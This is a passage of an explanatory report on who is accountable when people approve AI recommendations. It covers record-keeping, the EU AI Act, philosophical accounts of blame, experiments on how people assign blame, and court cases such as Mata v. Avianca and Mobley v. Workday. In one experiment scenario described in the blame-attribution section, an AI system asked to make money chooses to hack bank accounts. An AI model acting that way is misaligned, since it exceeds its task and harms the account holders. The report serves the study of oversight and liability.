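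The people whose conduct is in question should not control the evidence. Brömme recommends separating the staff and systems that keep the records from those that run the operation. A small organisation can approximate this with separate keys or an outside observer who can read the log but not edit it.

### Many approvals and no objection

Detailed records might help an organisation look innocent. The data team can show that the deposit was real, the vendor can show that its model performed as tested, the policy team can show that the rule permitted suspension, and the officer can show that the agent recommended it. Each recorded layer gives the agency another approval to cite in its defence, and a tribunal would see a long series of approvals with no objection, which looks like diligence.

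This is a serious risk, and more logging will not remove it. Solozobov concedes that one cannot tell from the logged data alone whether a reviewer's override was substantive or ceremonial. The same is surely true of approvals, which take less effort.

The layered record reduces the risk only if it describes the conditions in which people approved a decision without objecting. In case 4471, the officer had 40 seconds, had not read the file and had no button for sending a letter, so the approval is weak evidence that the suspension was justified. Without those details, the approval looks like an independent check. The agency should also record doubts, failed searches and rejected alternatives, which a template with space only for approvals would leave out.

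A lack of objections can also count against the agency. If officers approved every suspension the agent proposed in a month, and a sample check later found that most of the flags were wrong, the approvals would suggest that the reviews had achieved nothing.

The agency should still name one official who is accountable for the whole process. Otherwise, each person who wrote an entry can truthfully say that the fault lay in a different entry.

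### Cost and privacy

Computers can write most of the record with almost no effort, but officers need time to write their reasons. At two minutes per claim, this would take about 333 hours for all 10,000 claims in the earlier example, but about 22 hours for only the 670 that the model flagged. Solozobov's scheme has three levels of detail: lightweight, sampled and full. The agency could keep a full record whenever it proposes to reduce or stop a benefit, and a lighter one when it continues paying. It would also need full records for a random sample of the lighter cases to find people whom the model should have flagged but didn't.

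Brandes suggests another limit. If everything was already settled, there was no decision to explain, and an ordinary event log is enough. For example, the record of a pension that starts on a birthday does not need to give ten answers.

Full records also expose private information. The claimant's file contains her bank data and perhaps the name of the friend who repaid her, even though that friend has never dealt with the agency. The officer's file records a working day second by second. Only 18 per cent of the practitioners in the survey agreed that possible reuse of the data was a concern for their record-keeping. The agency can reduce the exposure by storing a reference to the bank entry instead of another copy, limiting who may see screen times, and keeping only the fields its rules and appeals require.

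Hash chains complicate deletion, because removing an old entry breaks the link to the next one. A common solution is to keep personal details in a separate store and put only their hashes in the chain. The agency can later delete the details without breaking the chain. It should also mix a random value into each hash and delete that value along with the details. Otherwise, someone could guess a name or an amount and check the guess against the hash.

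### The AI Act's logging duties

The EU's AI Act will require some of this logging for high-risk systems when its postponed duties take effect. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires such systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and monitor its operation.

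These purposes concern the system's safety more than the fairness of one decision. An agency could log every score and error message and still have no record of why an officer approved a suspension. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where the logs must identify the people who verified each result, according to datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*. Zhao criticises Article 12 for requiring recording without specifying which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

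Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026), a guide from the security software vendor FireTail, gives the same minimum for deployers under Article 26.

A benefits agency would often need to keep logs for more than six months. Kristen Mendyk says she learned of Michigan's fraud findings against her only in 2017, well over a year after the agency switched off the automatic process. If the agency had deleted its logs after six months, they would have been gone before she could ask for them. Data protection law still applies alongside the AI Act, so the agency cannot keep everything forever. It could keep each decision record until the time for appeals has passed and it has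 finished collecting any debt, and then delete the personal details.

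## Moral blame for a rubber-stamped decision

A good record shows who set an officer's quota, who limited the agent's options and who clicked "approve", but it does not settle whether any of them deserves blame. Blaming someone means judging that they acted wrongly without an adequate excuse. An agency can owe a claimant an explanation and her unpaid benefits even if everyone who handled her case behaved well.

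Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for an action only if they had enough control over it and met a condition about knowledge, as Rudy-Hiller explains in *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2022), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In the entry's example, John presses a button that starts a treadmill and makes Mary fall. On a first version of the knowledge condition, John is to blame only if he knew that the button would start the treadmill with Mary on it and grasped the moral significance of doing that. Knowing that he was pressing a button is not enough. Similarly, an officer who clicks "approve" knows that the click will suspend a benefit, but may not know that the claimant is honest.

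### Three officers and one wrong recommendation

Suppose three officers at the benefits agency each receive the recommendation to suspend the claimant whose friend repaid a loan, and all three approve it.

- The *careless officer* has 20 minutes for the case, a letter about the loan in the file, and the power to refuse without penalty. He knows that he is supposed to read the file. He finds files dull and approves without opening it.
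- The *hurried officer* has a quota that allows 40 seconds per case. He knows that a model produced the score and that he cannot read the file in time. His managers discipline officers who miss the quota.
- The *uninformed officer* has plenty of time and reads everything on the screen. The screen lists "undeclared income: 2,400" among the established facts. Nobody has told him that a model supplied the word "undeclared", and the claimant's letter is missing from his copy of the file.

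A bare approval log would record the three clicks identically, but the officers have very different excuses.

The careless officer did not know that the deposit was a loan. Ignorance usually excuses people, but not if they are to blame for it. *Ethics of ignorance* (Wieland, 2020) describes two rival views of when people are to blame for their ignorance. According to *volitionism*, they are culpable only if they were aware that they should inform themselves better. According to *attributionism*, they are culpable whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. The careless officer is to blame on both views, since he knew he should read the file and did not care enough to do it.

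Volitionists and attributionists disagree about whether to blame an officer who has approved thousands of recommendations and no longer thinks to read the file. A volitionist has to excuse him unless he knowingly let the habit form. An attributionist can blame him if the lapse shows that claimants matter little to him. Rudy argues in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance* that volitionism depends on too narrow an idea of control, and he bases control on a person's capacities instead. On an account of this kind, the officer is culpable if he was able to notice that he should check and had a fair chance to do so. This fits automation bias better than volitionism does, because people who defer to a machine seldom consciously choose to stop checking.

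None of these views makes the uninformed officer culpable. He controlled his click, but he had no reason to doubt the figure. His excuse would be weaker if he had seen a warning sign, such as a note of a phone call in which the claimant mentioned a loan. NEH's acting chairman was in a similar position, because he did not know about ChatGPT but had already objected to some of the cancellations.

The hurried officer is the hardest to judge because he knows more than the other two but can do less about it. If he has heard that most flags are wrong, he expects most of the people he suspends to be honest, but he cannot tell which ones and has no time to refuse many suspensions. His influence on the outcomes would be close to zero by Douer and Meyer's measure, but that measure covers only causal influence and does not settle whether he is excused.

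He could still work slowly and accept the discipline, complain to a senior manager, or resign. Whether he is to blame for the claimant's loss depends on how much people can fairly expect him to sacrifice to prevent it, and reasonable people will disagree about that. If he signs a form with the words "I have reviewed this case", he also tells the claimant and the tribunal something he knows is false. He has less excuse for this smaller wrong, because writing "not reviewed, no time" would be a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, provided that the software lets him write it.

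### Matthias's responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that anyone is to blame in such cases. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that the traditional rule, which holds a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does, is fair as long as they can predict its behaviour. A machine that learns from data can behave in ways that neither could have predicted, even in principle, so it would be unfair to hold them responsible for that behaviour. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

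The argument is strongest when nobody has been careless. Even if the developers tested the model thoroughly, the agency chose it carefully, and the officer followed good training, a claimant can lose her income because of a pattern in the data that nobody chose or noticed. Blaming the officer would mean punishing someone for bad luck, and blaming the program makes no sense.

One reply is that people can be responsible for results they could not predict. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin. The person cannot know how the coin will land, but chose to rely on it and cannot blame it afterwards. Similarly, the benefits agency cannot predict which honest claimants the model will flag, but it can find out that most of the flags are wrong. Whoever chose to suspend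 claimants based on those flags put their income at risk, and either knew this or could have found out with a simple test.

Human review weakens Matthias's argument further. A reviewer sees the model's output before it takes effect and only has to check it, which is often much easier than predicting it. The careless officer therefore cannot use the responsibility gap as an excuse. The other two officers could not check the output because other people had made checking impossible, and those people could have foreseen the result.

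*Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes responsibility gaps as situations in which no moral agent is responsible. By that definition, excusing the officer does not create a gap if a manager is to blame. A gap exists only if nobody upstream could reasonably have foreseen the error and no reviewer could have caught it. Such errors surely happen, but an agency that has never measured its false alarms cannot plausibly claim that its errors are among them.

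Another reply accepts that there are gaps but holds that they matter little. People already live with harms that are nobody's fault, such as a rare side effect of a carefully tested medicine. The agency can pay the claimant, apologise and repair the model without blaming anyone. That may well be enough after a single unforeseeable error. But if people come to expect gaps, an organisation gains by buying a system that nobody understands, because its staff can then truthfully say they did not know.

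An official act took the claimant's income, and besides money she may reasonably want somebody to admit that it was wrong. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticises research on human oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses a system instead of the person affected. An inquiry that ends by excusing the officer is fair to the officer, but the claimant still has no acknowledgement that she was wronged.

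### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want organisations to prevent such gaps by design. They write about *meaningful human control*, a phrase from the political debate about weapons that select their own targets. They argue that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough, because the person may have too little information or too few options, as when the task is "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on".

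One account of responsibility for machine-assisted decisions adapts a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A severe fear of open spaces fails the first condition, because it can keep someone indoors even when they see every reason to go out and help a stranger. The theory does not require a special human power outside the ordinary chain of causes. Handing part of a decision to a machine therefore does not in itself remove responsibility, as long as the people and the machine together still respond to reasons.

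This *tracking* condition requires the whole arrangement, including staff, software and procedures, to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it. One can test this by asking what would happen if the facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background. It gave correct answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow, which it labelled a wolf.

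The benefits agency can run the same test on a suspension. If a deposit of wages and a deposit from a friend both lead to suspension, the process does not track whether the money was wages. The process fails this test with all three officers, but different people could have fixed it in each case. The careless officer could have opened the file, the hurried officer's manager could have relaxed the quota, and the uninformed officer's software team could have labelled the amount as the model's inference.

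Tracking does not guarantee good decisions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals, and that people will disagree about whose reasons are relevant. If managers knowingly accepted wrongful suspensions to save money, the process might follow their wishes exactly, but it would then at least be easy to say who was to blame.

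### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

The other condition is *tracing*. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is still to blame for choosing to drink before driving. If somebody had secretly drugged the driver's tea, that person would be to blame instead. Philosophers mostly apply this idea to different moments in one person's life. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to groups, and require that people can always trace an outcome to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

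The main example is a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic system for avoiding collisions. The pilot ought to check beforehand whether the system will let him do what he may need to in an emergency. If he could have checked but didn't, he may be to blame for a collision that he could no longer prevent. But no pilot can inspect everything, so he has to rely on engineers, mechanics and inspectors. If they let him down through no fault of his own, they may be to blame. Designers also have a duty to make such a check possible for the system's users.

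The hurried officer's blame depends on what he knew when he took on the work. An experienced officer who agreed to the quota in return for a bonus, knowing it would end proper review, is to blame for that agreement and therefore for every later approval. A recruit who learned of the quota on the first day and needed the wages bears little or no blame. More of the blame belongs to the manager who set the quota, if that manager knew how long it takes to read a file. The manager resembles the captain in a well-known philosophical example, who tells a man called Jim to choose one prisoner to be shot or see them all die. Jim chooses, but the captain created the situation in which every option is terrible.

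People can also be to blame for acting out of habit if their earlier choices formed the habit. A passage in Timpe's *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* suggests that someone may be responsible for an act that follows inevitably from his character, if his earlier choices made him the kind of person who would act that way. An officer who began skipping files when he had time to read them might be responsible in this way for no longer noticing that he skips them.

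Tracing has limits, because the earlier choice must also meet the conditions for blame. Drivers who drink know what alcohol does, but a manager who set the quota may have honestly believed the vendor's claim that the model was nearly always right. The manager may still be to blame if they should have tested that claim, but the search for someone to blame may end with a person who had no reason to doubt what others had told them. A log with a name at every step can identify who approved the quota, but blame requires someone who understood, or should have understood, what the quota would do.

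### The moral crumple zone and Air France 447

The public often blames someone while philosophers are still looking for the person who deserves it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses its title phrase for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The phrase comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest operator similarly protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the operator's.

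One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot gave control back to the pilots, and the computer no longer prevented them from stalling the aircraft. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it.

Elish accepts that the pilots made this mistake and had enough time and knowledge to correct it. But the controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. When the nose rose too far, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right response, but each time a pilot did so, the warning came back. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft they mainly monitored. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had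 begun replacing them on this model, though not yet on this aircraft. American news reports still focused on the pilots.

Elish sees this as more than ordinary scapegoating because the rules direct the blame towards the pilot. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed. An agency does something similar when it certifies that its model performs as specified and leaves all other errors to "officer review".

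On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 Paris-Rio crash, reversing a 2023 acquittal. The presiding judge said the lower court had overlooked the causal chain within which the pilots acted, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). The court called the companies "solely and entirely responsible", which goes further than Elish because it assigns the pilots no responsibility. Both companies said they would appeal, as Associated Press reported in *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing after Airbus, Air France guilty* (2026).

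Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it had not delivered the dose. The technicians could not have known, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public. The uninformed officer resembles those technicians. The hurried officer is more likely to become a crumple zone, because he knew that something was wrong and his name is on every file.

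All these accounts allow blaming the careless officer and excusing the uninformed one, but they differ over the hurried officer. A follower of Matthias could excuse him, and also his managers if they had honestly trusted the model. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would look for someone upstream who understood the system. If there were no such person, they would call that a design fault the agency should have fixed before switching the system on. Elish warns that the public will probably blame the hurried officer anyway. She does not offer a way to calculate his fair share of blame, so her account needs something like the conditions of control and knowledge to show that a particular operator has been blamed too much.

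### How people divide blame in experiments

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies of how about 1,800 people assigned blame. Participants read about a two-member bank team that had made a mistake while processing loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The team was either two people or a person and an AI system, and the story did not reveal which member was at fault. Participants then used sliders to divide responsibility between the two on a scale of 100.

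Participants assigned between 7 and 14 more points to the person when the other team member was an AI system, even when they imagined themselves as that person. In the first study, they assigned themselves 47.8 points when paired with an AI system and 40.8 when paired with a colleague. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference partly to a belief that AI systems have less autonomy. In the second study, that belief accounted for about 5 of the 12 extra points.

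People sometimes blame an AI system more than the human who used it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described a theft from bank accounts and asked participants to rate each party's blame separately from 0 to 100. When a user asked an AI system to make money and the system chose to hack the accounts, participants gave the system an average of 74 and the user 50. When the user ordered the hacking, they gave the system 47 and the user 87. When the roles were reversed, so that the system ordered the hacking and a person carried it out, they gave the person 87 and the system 57. This last version is the closest to a reviewer carrying out a machine's proposal, although the hacker, unlike most reviewers, knew that the act was wrong.

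People may act differently when blaming someone costs them money. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), people first chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity, some after receiving advice from a person or GPT-4. A further 633 Americans could then spend up to 20 of their own points to punish each choice, and every point they spent took three from the chooser. They spent an average of 5.4 points on selfish choosers who had received no advice and 4.3, about a fifth less, on those who had followed selfish advice. It made no difference whether the advice came from a person or GPT-4.

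Reviewers also judge their own responsibility. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone and chose an action whenever it got into trouble. A support system offered each person six, four, two or one of the six possible actions. People could also reject every action, but those with a single option did so only 22 times in about 700 decisions. In the last round, every action led to a crash. Participants with one option felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, but having six options rather than two made no significant difference.

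That pattern could tempt a designer to add a second button that does nothing, because it might still make officers feel responsible. Faas and colleagues call such options pseudo-choices and argue that they do not make anyone morally responsible. The study did not test useless buttons, so people might not be fooled by them.

These findings describe how people assign blame but cannot show who deserves it. The participants in the loan studies had no evidence about who had made the mistake, so their answers reflected assumptions about people and machines. If software cannot bear moral responsibility, everyone who gave the AI system half the points was mistaken. The strength of the hurried officer's excuse depends on what he could have done, not on how many people blame him. The experiments are more useful for predicting how managers, journalists or jurors may misplace blame.

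### Whether layers sharpen blame or spread it

One such mistake, blaming a user less because the AI system is described as separate parts, bears directly on dividing a decision into layers. In another study, Carro and Lagnado told the story in which the user asks only for money, but described the AI system as a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The user had done the same thing, yet their average blame fell from 50 to 28. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they didn't have to blame one party less in order to blame another more. Adding a developer who had skipped safety tests also lowered the user's ratings.

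A benefits agency could avoid blame by describing its process in so many parts that nobody looks very guilty. Montgomery describes a rejected job applicant facing a chain in which every participant can blame the one next to them. This is the old problem of many hands, and a detailed record with six authors might make it worse.

One person's blame for a decision does not shrink because others are also to blame. If two lifeguards both leave a beach early and a swimmer drowns, each is to blame for leaving, and neither is only half at fault. In the same way, the manager's quota is no less wrong because the vendor exaggerated the model's accuracy. Layers can make blame more specific because each has its own duty. The head of fraud policy should know how many honest people the threshold will flag, and the service design team should know which options the agent lacks. A tribunal can ask the official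 named for each layer whether they met that duty.

Naming an official for each layer is not enough when the fault lies in what the layers assume about each other. Suppose the data team tested the model and found it good enough for sending letters of inquiry. The policy team allowed suspensions because it assumed that officers would read the files. The manager set a quota of 40 seconds because the data team had called the model good enough. Each relied on what another had said or seemed to promise, and perhaps none was careless, but nobody had the job of comparing their assumptions.

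The official accountable for the whole process must therefore have a duty to make that comparison, and the power to see every record, change the quota and stop the suspensions. Without that power, the official would be another, more senior moral crumple zone, blamed for a process they couldn't control. If the agency started the process without appointing anyone, the executives who approved the launch are to blame, since they could easily have foreseen that no one would check how the parts worked together.

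Blaming the organisation can leave open whether any individual is to blame. After the Air France verdict, Nelson Faria Marinho, who lost his son in the crash and heads a Brazilian victims' association, told Associated Press that he wanted prison sentences for the executives of the time. The case had addressed the two companies' responsibility, not any individual's.

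## Legal liability of the signer, the organisation and the vendor

A court can order someone to pay without deciding that anyone is morally to blame. In most legal systems, an employer has to compensate people its employees carelessly injure while working, even if its managers did nothing wrong. Several parties can also be liable for the same loss. When a person approves a harmful model output, who is liable depends on the country, the kind of harm and the legal claim.

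### Lawyers who signed a chatbot's citations

The rules are clearest for professionals whose signature counts as a promise. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in a US federal court certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court called this the signer's "personal, nondelegable responsibility".

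In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York applied the rule to a brief containing chatbot output. Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim, and it produced court decisions that did not exist. He was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief. LoDuca trusted Schwartz, whom he had known for decades, and read none of the cases. Judge Castel fined the two men and their firm $5,000.

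LoDuca resembles an officer who approves a recommendation because he trusts its source, and that trust did not excuse him. But Judge Castel fined the lawyers for bad faith, because they stood by the cases after the airline's lawyers and the court could not find them. He suggested that admitting the problem early would have made a great difference. He also saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool.

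The High Court of England and Wales took a similar approach in *Ayinde v Haringey* and a second case heard with it (2025). In the second case, a solicitor had relied on legal research that his client had done with AI. Of the 45 authorities cited, 18 did not exist. The judges referred him to his regulator and said that the duty to check also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research.

These rulings are hard to apply to the benefits officer. A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute, but the officer could not have discovered the loan in 40 seconds. The officer also made no promise to a court, and officials often have some immunity from personal claims, as two supervisors did in the Michigan litigation.

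### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

A doctor owes the patient reasonable care. In the United States, a jury usually compares the doctor's conduct with what a reasonably competent doctor would have done. In England, under the *Bolam* test (1957), conduct meets the standard if a responsible body of medical opinion would support it, but since *Bolitho* (1997) a judge can reject an opinion that does not withstand logical analysis. Neither test has an exception for advice from software. Courts have not settled when following or rejecting an AI system's advice falls below the standard.

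In *Wickline v. State of California* (1986), a surgeon asked the state's health programme, which was the patient's insurer, to pay for eight more days in hospital, and it approved four. The doctors discharged the patient without asking again, and she later lost her leg. The appeal court held that the state was not liable, because the doctors had decided on the discharge. It added that a doctor who complies with an insurer's limit without protest, against their own medical judgement, remains responsible for the patient. It also said that an insurer can be liable if defects in its cost-control system lead to a bad medical decision. The court did not need that remark to decide the case, but a patient could try to apply it to an insurer that uses a length-of-stay forecast as a target.

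Experiments with mock jurors suggest how lay people might apply the standard. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. When the AI system had recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar protection.

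*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) presented more than 1,300 American adults with the case of a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The table shows how many would have found against the radiologist.

| What the AI system did | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% | 65% |
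| It also missed the abnormality | 50% | 64% |
| It found the abnormality | 73% | 79% |

Agreeing with software that was wrong gave the radiologist little protection, since the difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. Disagreeing with software that was right raised the share of participants who found the radiologist liable by 23 percentage points in one scenario and 15 in the other. A radiologist who knew this might order unnecessary tests rather than overrule a false alarm. Participants read short scenarios and did not deliberate as a jury, so the percentages cannot be used to predict real verdicts.

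### Organisations that publish what a model writes

Two well-known rulings hold organisations to their AI systems' words. Both concern statements that reached the public without an employee approving them.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal remarked that this argument in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. Air Canada also pointed out that another page of its website gave the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site over another. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that the airline had carelessly given false information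 on which the customer reasonably relied. The airline had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The decision does not bind other courts.

The German case concerned Google's AI Overviews, which summarise search results at the top of the page. On 28 May 2026 LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ruled for two publishers. Google's autocomplete had suggested searching for a publisher's name with the German word for "scam". The resulting overview began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and frequent changes of name. The AI system had mixed in information about other companies, and none of the linked pages connected the publishers with those companies.

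*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German law treats a conventional search engine as an indirect contributor to an infringement and holds it liable only after someone notifies it of a clear violation. But the Munich judges held Google directly responsible because its system had composed new statements in its own words, and only Google could influence the algorithm. They added that the publishers could not have sued the linked websites, which had never made the claims. Google argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly, but the judges answered that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally release whoever made it from liability.

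The publishers won an injunction but not damages. The injunction did not require them to prove that Google was at fault. The publishers had complained in February, so the judges left open whether Google's duty to check begins only when someone complains.

German courts disagree about AI Overviews. In a trademark dispute, a Berlin court held on 1 June 2026 that users understand them as summaries of other people's websites, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). The overview in that case had repeated its sources accurately, so the Berlin and Munich results are compatible, although their reasoning is not. Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* reports that Google settled the Munich case before an appeal ruling. In September, a court in Aachen followed the Munich reasoning in a temporary order, after Google's AI Mode had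 attributed another man's criminal proceedings to a doctor.

These rulings make it hard for an organisation to disown a model's text, as does the ruling that ChatGPT's grant classifications were the US government's own. They do not address what happens when an employee adopts a model's recommendation.

### The cat's paw

In American employment law, the "cat's paw" doctrine applies when an unbiased manager acts on a biased colleague's recommendation. The name comes from a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire, and the cat burns its paw while the monkey eats the chestnuts.

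The leading case is *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Vincent Staub was a hospital technician in Illinois and a member of the Army Reserve. Two supervisors resented his absences for military duty. One gave him a disciplinary warning, and the other later reported that he had broken its terms. Linda Buck, a senior human resources manager with no hostility to the military, reviewed his file and dismissed him. Staub complained that a supervisor had invented the grounds for the warning, but Buck did not raise this with that supervisor.

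The Supreme Court held that an employer is liable under the law protecting military service if three conditions are met:

- a supervisor acts out of hostility to that service;
- the supervisor intends the act to cause a dismissal or similar penalty;
- the act is a proximate cause of the penalty, meaning that the connection is not too remote.

Buck's own judgement did not break the causal connection, because an event can have several proximate causes. An independent investigation does not automatically protect the employer either, because the supervisor's report can remain a cause if the investigator takes it into account without establishing that the dismissal was justified apart from it.

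The reasoning about causation also applies well to a model. An officer who reads only an agent's report has done less than Buck, so the officer's approval should not make the agent's contribution too remote to count as a cause. The first two conditions are harder to meet, because a model has no hostility and probably no intention in the legal sense.

A claimant could look for a person's motive instead. If a manager writes a prompt to screen out reservists, the model is the manager's tool, and the doctrine should apply much as it did to the disciplinary warning. The case is weaker if the model learned from ratings by supervisors who disliked reservists. Those supervisors had the motive, but they did not intend to harm an applicant they had never heard of, and no settled rule extends *Staub* to that situation.

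Claimants often do not need to prove a motive. Under the US theory of *disparate impact*, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), an employment practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group and the employer cannot justify it. The cat's paw theory matters more for claims that require intent, such as most claims of unequal treatment under the US Constitution.

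### Workday and the employers who use it

Derek Mobley's case against Workday tests whether the vendor can be liable too. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

Three US federal laws forbid job discrimination by an employer or "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that a software vendor can be such an agent if employers have delegated a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants. She put a hypothetical to Workday's lawyers in which a vendor designs a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges without the employers' knowledge. The employers would not have intended to discriminate,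 so unless the vendor counted as an agent, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

Lin's reasoning depends on what the software does. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools recommend some candidates and reject others, rather than simply applying the employer's criteria. In a passage quoted by the law firm Seyfarth, Lin contrasted Workday with simple tools that do not do this. A vendor whose software only checks whether applicants hold a required licence therefore has a stronger defence than one whose model ranks them. In the licence check, the employer wrote the rule and the software produced a policy determination.

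Lin dismissed the claim that Workday intended employers to discriminate. She also found that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that the company finds workers for employers. She allowed the disparate impact claims to proceed.

In its defence, Workday told HR Dive that its "customers maintain full control of their hiring processes" and that its tools assess only job qualifications. Workday's role will look much smaller if the evidence shows that recruiters evaluated the candidates whom the tools ranked low, but the recruiters' formal control will matter little if they seldom saw those candidates.

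Lin approved a collective action in May 2025, which let other applicants join. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) describes her order of 22 June 2026, which allowed claims under California's own discrimination law to proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its Californian headquarters. Lin rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on its customers' liability. She cited *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), in which the California Supreme Court held that an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own conduct. An applicant may therefore be able to sue Workday under that law without first proving a case against each employer.

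The plaintiffs then asked for class status in September 2026. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs' experts found that rejections of Black applicants exceeded the expected number by more than 18 standard deviations, and rejections of women by more than 15. These figures make chance an implausible explanation, but they do not measure the size of the gap. If a tool advanced 20 per cent of one million applicants in one group and 19 per cent of one million in another, the difference would be about 18 standard deviations, although the second group's success rate would be 95 per cent of the first's. The size of the gap, and whether job requirements explain it, will matter as much as the standard deviations.

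Workday asked the court on 10 November to end the collective action, arguing that the plaintiffs cannot show its tools affected them all in the same way (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*). No court has decided whether the tools discriminated. The rulings so far establish that the claims can go forward if the alleged facts are true.

Employers can still face legal claims whatever happens to Workday. Montgomery notes that buying a screening tool from a vendor does not release an employer from liability for discriminatory results.

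### The EU's new product liability rules

An injured person can also claim against the vendor under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is strictly liable for harm caused by a defect, so the injured person does not have to prove carelessness.

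The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, which can be hard with a complex model. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes a further presumption that applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. To use this presumption, the claimant must also show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the company can rebut it.

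The directive also limits a defence that vendors have often used. Tschider (2024) warns in *Humans Outside the Loop* that a human in the loop can shield an AI system's creator from liability in the United States, because the creator can blame the harm on the human's error. Under the EU directive, a third party's mistake does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the injured person. If a defective diagnostic program and a careless doctor together injure a patient, the patient can claim the full loss from the program's manufacturer. The manufacturer may then be able to recover part of it from the hospital under national law.

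The directive will seldom help a rejected job applicant or a benefits claimant. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to certain property and data. It also covers income lost as a result of such harm, but not purely financial loss or discrimination in itself. To sue the vendor under the directive, the claimant in the invented case would need to have suffered a harm it covers, such as an illness caused by the suspension, and to connect that harm to a defect in the model. No court has tested such a claim.

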